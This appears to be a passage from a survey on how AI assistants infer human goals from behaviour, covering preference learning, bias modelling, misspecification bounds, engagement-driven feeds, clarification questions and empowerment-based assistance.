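Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback. They favour a wider range of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and comments.

Comparisons have an advantage, though, because a rater who is generous to every answer does no harm. Only the difference between two rewards affects which answer the rater chooses. Ji and Chen turned ratings into comparisons for a similar reason.

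Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that summed reward is simple to work with and has been studied for years. They also argue that no model of how people judge will match their judgments exactly, since people differ and much of what influences them is hard to model. Richer feedback has the same problem because it also requires a model of the person.

Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the assistant directly to make preferred answers more likely, using the same assumption about how raters choose. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem when raters see only part of the work. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual examples marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data, which rarely comes in pairs.

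Developers also combine human judgements with other evidence. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with its published rules for model behaviour. Developers have to decide how much each of these signals counts, and OpenAI says choosing the right set is difficult.

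## When the model of the person is wrong

Every method so far assumes something about how people turn what they want into actions or ratings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a developer who doubts the assumption cannot correct it by having the program infer a person's goals and her typical mistakes together from behaviour alone.

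### One click, opposite goals

A program asks a user whether to keep or delete a file, and she clicks "delete". Three explanations fit the click. She may want the file gone and have chosen correctly, she may want to keep it but reliably pick the wrong button, or she may not care and click "delete" out of habit.

More clicks won't show whether a user tends to choose the better or the worse option. Under noisy-rational choice, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on β times the difference in their value to the user. A user with β = 1 who values deleting by 1 more than keeping will click "delete" 73% of the time. A user with β = −1, who tends to choose the worse option, will do the same if she values deleting by 1 less than keeping. If a program initially assigns the second explanation a probability of 1%, it will still assign it 1% after a thousand clicks, because each click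 is equally likely under both.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is everything that turns R into behaviour, including all her biases. They assume that the program already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, and prove three things:

- For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner leads from one to the other. It can simply ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.
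- If p and R fit her behaviour, so do their negatives, and the two explanations are about equally simple.
- Some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one that fits. One is that she wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that she values doing whatever she does, for its own sake.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their proofs assume a programming language in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little code. We therefore can't reliably tell a person's goal from its opposite by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

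"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" only conjectures that the explanation of a person's behaviour that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Its arguments are that human biases are numerous and specific, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple theory despite centuries of trying. These arguments are weaker than the paper's proofs, because human behaviour is complicated and a complicated explanation might still be the simplest one that fits. But even if the conjecture is false, explanations that assign a person opposite goals are still almost equally simple.

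The problem can arise with ordinary behaviour too. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have been convinced by his confidence that his hand is better. An observer could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

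Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, together with enough data, will make it possible to infer a person's goals. People judge each other's goals every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. In the file example, one such assumption, that β is positive, is enough to rule out the user who prefers the wrong button.

### Temptation and false belief

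A developer can also tell the program which mistakes to expect. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled people who give in to temptation or have false beliefs. Their imaginary people walk through a small town and choose between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store for lunch.

Temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 10 and the donut store is worth 6. When the donut store is three steps away and the café is five, the donut store's discounted value is 6/4, or 1.5, and the café's is 10/6, or about 1.7, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut store, the donuts are worth the full 6 and the café, two steps away, is worth only about 3.3, so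 she goes in. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 per step, the café would be worth more the whole way.

Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive walker, who doesn't foresee this change of mind, from a sophisticated one, who does and takes a longer route to avoid the donuts. Their program uses Bayes' rule to infer the walker's type, values, beliefs, impatience and randomness at the same time.

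In one test, a walker ate donuts on the first and third days, and took the longer route to the café on the second. The program estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the second day as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% thought she preferred the café. The program's estimate was close to the human judgement, but both were nearly evenly split, so the three days did not settle which she preferred.

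The longer route also passes the noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and thought it was open. Unlike the limited-search models tested on the gem puzzle, this program can represent such a belief. But it can't be sure she held it, so it can conclude only that she probably likes noodles if she thought the shop was open. If she knew it was closed, her route isn't evidence either way.

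People's inferences also depend on what they think the walker knows. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that she knew the town and showed them earlier trips to the café. These participants rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Among other participants, who got no such information and wrote their own explanations, many mentioned false beliefs or a plain liking for one restaurant. The program also gave these explanations a higher probability than temptation.

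Since the walkers were imaginary, the experiments could only test whether the program's inferences match those of human observers, who may be wrong about real people. Evans and colleagues say the same kind of discounting can explain procrastination, but they did not test this. Their program also recognises only the mistakes its designers thought to include.

### Learning the mistakes from behaviour

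In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to avoid listing people's mistakes in advance. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A program that accounted only for impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

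They simulated people walking around random maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. A step sometimes went sideways by accident. The walkers had five biases:

- Naive impatience: the walker doesn't foresee giving in to a small reward on the way to a large one.
- Sophisticated impatience: the walker foresees this and takes a detour.
- Overconfidence: the walker underestimates the chance of a sideways step and takes risky short cuts.
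- Underconfidence: the walker overestimates that chance and takes needlessly long routes.
- Short-sightedness: the walker notices only nearby rewards.

There were six walkers in total, including an unbiased one. Each had two versions, one that always followed its plan and one that also made random slips.

The program uses a neural network as its model of the planner. Given a map and a set of rewards, the network predicts what the walker will do on each square. To infer unknown rewards, the program adjusts its guess until the network's predictions match the walker's behaviour.

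Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that this needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues always assumed that a walker plans the same way on similar maps, and they tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the program the rewards on 7,000 maps. It learned from these how the walker plans, then inferred the rewards on another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the walker was fairly competent. The program first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the guessed rewards together on 8,000 maps.

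Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards. The table averages these scores over groups of walkers.

| Model of the walker | Without slips | With slips | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes noisy-rational choice | 75% | 85% | 80% |
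| Network, learns biases from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learns biases from a competent start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact calculation for a perfect planner | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the walkers' biases gave the best average scores. The gain was clearest for impatient walkers who also slipped, where the program that knew some rewards scored about 99% and the one that assumed noisy-rational choice scored about 76%. The program that started by assuming competence did no better than the noisy-rational one, so learning impatience apparently required known rewards.

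For walkers who never slipped, however, learning their biases was no better than assuming they had none. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased walker who still reaches the best square shows the program where that square is, and the program needs little else to do well. The exact calculation did better than both approaches. The network only approximates planning, and with these walkers the approximation hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. Shah and colleagues conclude that the method will need better networks before it is practical.

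The exact calculation did badly when walkers slipped, scoring only 9% with two of them, but it was built for a walker who plans perfectly. An exact calculation for noisy-rational choice would have been a fairer comparison. The published results don't include one, so they don't show whether learning a person's biases works better than a well-built version of the usual model.

Shah and colleagues also removed the competent start, leaving only the assumption that each walker plans consistently. The program's score fell to 3%, but on maps with the walls moved it correctly predicted 72% of the unbiased walker's actions, up from 64% with the competent start. A developer who compared the two versions only on their predictions would have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted.

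Real users would be much harder to learn from. The program saw what each walker would do on every square of thousands of maps, whereas a spreadsheet user shows only one path through each task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and that their experiments included no real people. Known rewards are also hard to get. Researchers can set the goal by assigning tasks, as they did for the Linux volunteers, but people may make different mistakes on tasks they choose themselves.

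Language models might learn such patterns from fewer examples. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) tests whether a model can learn a person's attitude to risk from her choices and then recommend choices in new problems. The model learned reliably for some kinds of decision maker and kept failing for others. The people in this test are averse to disappointment, and the test counts a recommendation as correct if it respects that aversion. Another designer might treat it as a bias to correct. People's choices would be the same either way, so someone has to decide which parts of a person's behaviour an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

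### The cost of a small error

No model of a person will be exactly right, so a developer needs to know how much harm a small error in the model can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that however close the assumed model is to the truth, there is a possible person for whom the program's squared error in inferring the person's goals is more than half the largest possible.

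Hong and colleagues' construction works for continuous actions, such as setting a slider. Suppose a program sees a user set her screen's brightness to exactly 97.31% and infers that she likes bright screens. But people who like dark screens might have an odd habit of choosing exactly 97.31%. Because the habit covers such a narrow range, the program's model would be nearly perfect overall but wrong about the one setting it observed. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide with the data.

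They also give a condition under which small errors stay small. They measure the error in the model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions she takes. If a user picks the better option 73% of the time and the program assumes 95%, the divergence is about 0.27. When the condition holds, then on average:

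squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action changes as the reward changes. If c is 4, a divergence of 0.02 limits the squared error to 0.01, and so limits the typical error to 0.1. Improving the model always lowers this limit.

Roughly, the condition is that an action can't become less likely and then more likely again as the reward for something keeps rising. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple grid can violate this condition. In their grid, going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up therefore fits both a low and a high reward, and a small change in the model could switch the program's inference from one to the other.

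For two particular mistakes, false beliefs about what actions do and impatience, the divergence provably grows at most in proportion to the size of the mistake. Small enough mistakes of these kinds therefore do little harm, but the limits are far too loose to help a developer decide when a model is good enough. In the paper's gridworld, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit for false beliefs is 75,000 times the size of the error in those beliefs.

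Experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging. In gridworlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the model of the person improved. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. A program whose model assumed skilled play therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimates improved as the researchers mixed more of the recorded behaviour into the model. However, a developer who has to guess at people's biases can't improve a model so directly, and the program only had to infer one number, the position of the landing pad.

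Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the model of the person are harmless, even with unlimited data. They count an inferred reward function as correct if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. A less strict version requires only that the same policies are best under both. An error is then harmless exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent reward function.

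Assuming the wrong β passes this test if the sign is right, because the error only multiplies every reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Assuming a positive β for the user with β = −1 fails because it reverses the ranking. Crediting a user with a point for opening a menu and deducting it when she leaves is also harmless, because the points cancel out over any complete plan. But if a user habitually accepts the top suggestion, the program will infer that she values whatever is at the top, and no harmless adjustment turns that into what she wants.

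In the worked example with actions A and B, assuming β = 3 instead of 1 was harmless only in the sense that unlimited data would still lead the program to the right ranking. After three clicks the program was far too confident, and an assistant has to decide after a few clicks. The assistant must also weigh the user's reward against the disadvantage of interrupting her, and overestimating the reward would make it interrupt too often.

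### Mistakes that reveal a goal

A known bias can make inference easier. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a walker next to a hole, with one prize above and another below. A rational walker moves away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her step doesn't show which she prefers. An optimistic walker ignores the danger and heads for the larger prize, so her step reveals her preference.

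If two prizes are equally likely to be a walker's favourite, and an optimist steps towards her favourite 90% of the time, seeing her step towards one prize raises the probability that it is her favourite from 50% to 90%. The same step by a rational walker leaves the probability at 50%. Unwise risks therefore reveal more about people's goals than the behaviour of people who always play safe, since they act alike whatever they want.

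The program has this advantage only if it models her as an optimist. If it assumes instead that she understands the danger, it may treat her step as a slip and ignore it, or infer that she values the prize enough to risk falling in.

### Goals and options that the program left out

A program can have a good model of how people choose and still leave the user's goal out of the goals it considers. Suppose the spreadsheet program considers only totals, sorting and charts, and a user wants to hide a column. Her next four clicks each have probability 0.02 if she wants to sort and 0.01 if she wants a total or a chart. All three goals explain her clicks poorly, but sorting explains them best. If the three goals started out equally likely, sorting now has a posterior probability of 89%.

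One remedy is to add "something else" as a goal. Suppose it has a prior of 5% and gives each of 20 commands the same probability, 0.05. The four clicks then raise the probability of "something else" to 85%, so the user's goal is probably not one of those listed, and the program can do nothing or ask her what she wants. This works only when the missing goal leads to unusual behaviour. A user who wants to sort just the visible rows will click much like one who wants to sort every row, so the program will assign a high probability to the wrong goal and sort them all.

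The program can also be wrong about which options the user was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines this problem. If someone adds up a spreadsheet column on a calculator and types in the result, a program might infer that she wants a fixed number instead of a formula that updates. But she may not know that the sum command exists, in which case her action isn't evidence that she would reject the formula.

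### Social media feeds

Social media companies infer what people want mostly from what they click, watch and share. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model users who make choices in the moment that they would rather not have made. The platform in their model aims to make its users better off but observes only their engagement.

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows the difficulty. Each post takes time that is worth 0.5 to the user, and she reads ten posts worth 1 each, so a session is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to her. The platform can now change the feed in two ways:

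| Feed | Posts read | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ten useful posts | 10 | 5 |
| Nine more useful posts | 19 | 9.5 |
| Nine tempting posts worth nothing | 19 | 0.5 |
| Eleven tempting posts worth nothing | 21, until she quits | −0.5 |

Adding nine posts of either kind raises engagement by the same amount, but nine tempting posts remove nearly all of the session's value, while nine of the other kind nearly double it. Two more tempting posts make its value negative. She may then delete the app, and her engagement falls from its highest level to zero. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, changes to a platform can also steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit. More engagement in the model can make users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes.

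Under a noisy-rational model, the long session would be strong evidence that she values the tempting posts, and estimating β more precisely would not help. The platform needs a different kind of evidence. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing its engagement-based ranking with what users said they preferred. Such a comparison can distinguish the two feeds with 19 posts, which engagement alone can't.

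Inferring goals from what people say they want also requires a model of the person. If someone says she wants long news reports but reads only gossip, her reading may be the mistake, or she may have said it because it sounds better than admitting that she likes gossip. A company that ranks posts by stated preferences assumes that the statements are right, which is the kind of assumption that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, data alone can't supply.

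### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask the user what she wants, and her answer may correct what it wrongly inferred from her actions. In the gem puzzles, CLIPS inferred the player's goal much better from her moves and instructions together than from her moves alone, though the players gave those instructions without being asked.

The assistant in the 2026 paper *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents* asks the user a question when the value of the answer outweighs the user's effort. But it calculates this from its own probabilities, which a wrong model of the user distorts.

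After the user looking for the sort command makes three clicks in the wrong menu, the program assigns a low probability to her true goal. Suppose it then prompts her to say what she wants, and people answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If she names her true goal, her answer multiplies the odds of that goal by 19.

| Assumed β | Probability of her true goal before asking | After she answers |
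|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

With β = 3, the program would give almost no weight to her answer. It probably wouldn't ask, because it would calculate that her answer would add almost no information. An assistant that is confidently wrong therefore needs some other trigger for asking. A developer could limit how much repeated clicks count as evidence, or have the assistant ask before any action that is hard to undo, however confident it is.

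Asking also assumes that the user knows the answer. Someone who wants her rows sorted can say so, but in Sapkota and colleagues' 2026 study of long-term goals, some participants rejected what the program had inferred about them and couldn't say what would be right.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant might avoid the problem by helping with whatever the person turns out to want. *AvE* (2020) proposes that the assistant should increase the person's empowerment, which is how much their actions can affect what happens next.

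Researchers measure empowerment by the mutual information between a person's actions and the later state of the world, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other. Suppose a person is in a room with four doors, each leading to a different place. If three are locked, she can only end up in one place whatever she tries, so her empowerment is 0 bits. An assistant can raise it without knowing where she wants to go. Unlocking a second door lets her choose between two places, which is 1 bit, and with all four doors open she has 2 bits.

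*AvE* tested the idea in several environments and reports that its agents learned to help people reach goals the agents knew nothing about. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues prove that, when future rewards carry enough weight, an assistant that increases a person's empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum on the reward she can expect.

The proof assumes that all possible reward functions are equally likely and averages over them, so it gives a spreadsheet user's wish to have her figures sorted the same weight as a wish to have them scrambled, although the first is far more likely. For the minimum, it also assumes that the person acts by a version of noisy-rational choice. An assistant that opens four doors helps only if the person notices that they are open, so this approach still relies on a model of the person, though a less detailed one.

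An assistant that ignores the user's goal also misses some chances to help. In Fern and colleagues' door-opening task, an assistant that inferred the goal saved the user more than twice as much work as one that opened doors at random. Random opening is cruder than increasing empowerment, but the gap suggests how much a good guess about the goal can help.

People sometimes want fewer options. Evans and colleagues' sophisticated walker takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the donut store. An assistant that opened another donut store on her route would increase her empowerment but make it harder for her to reach the café.
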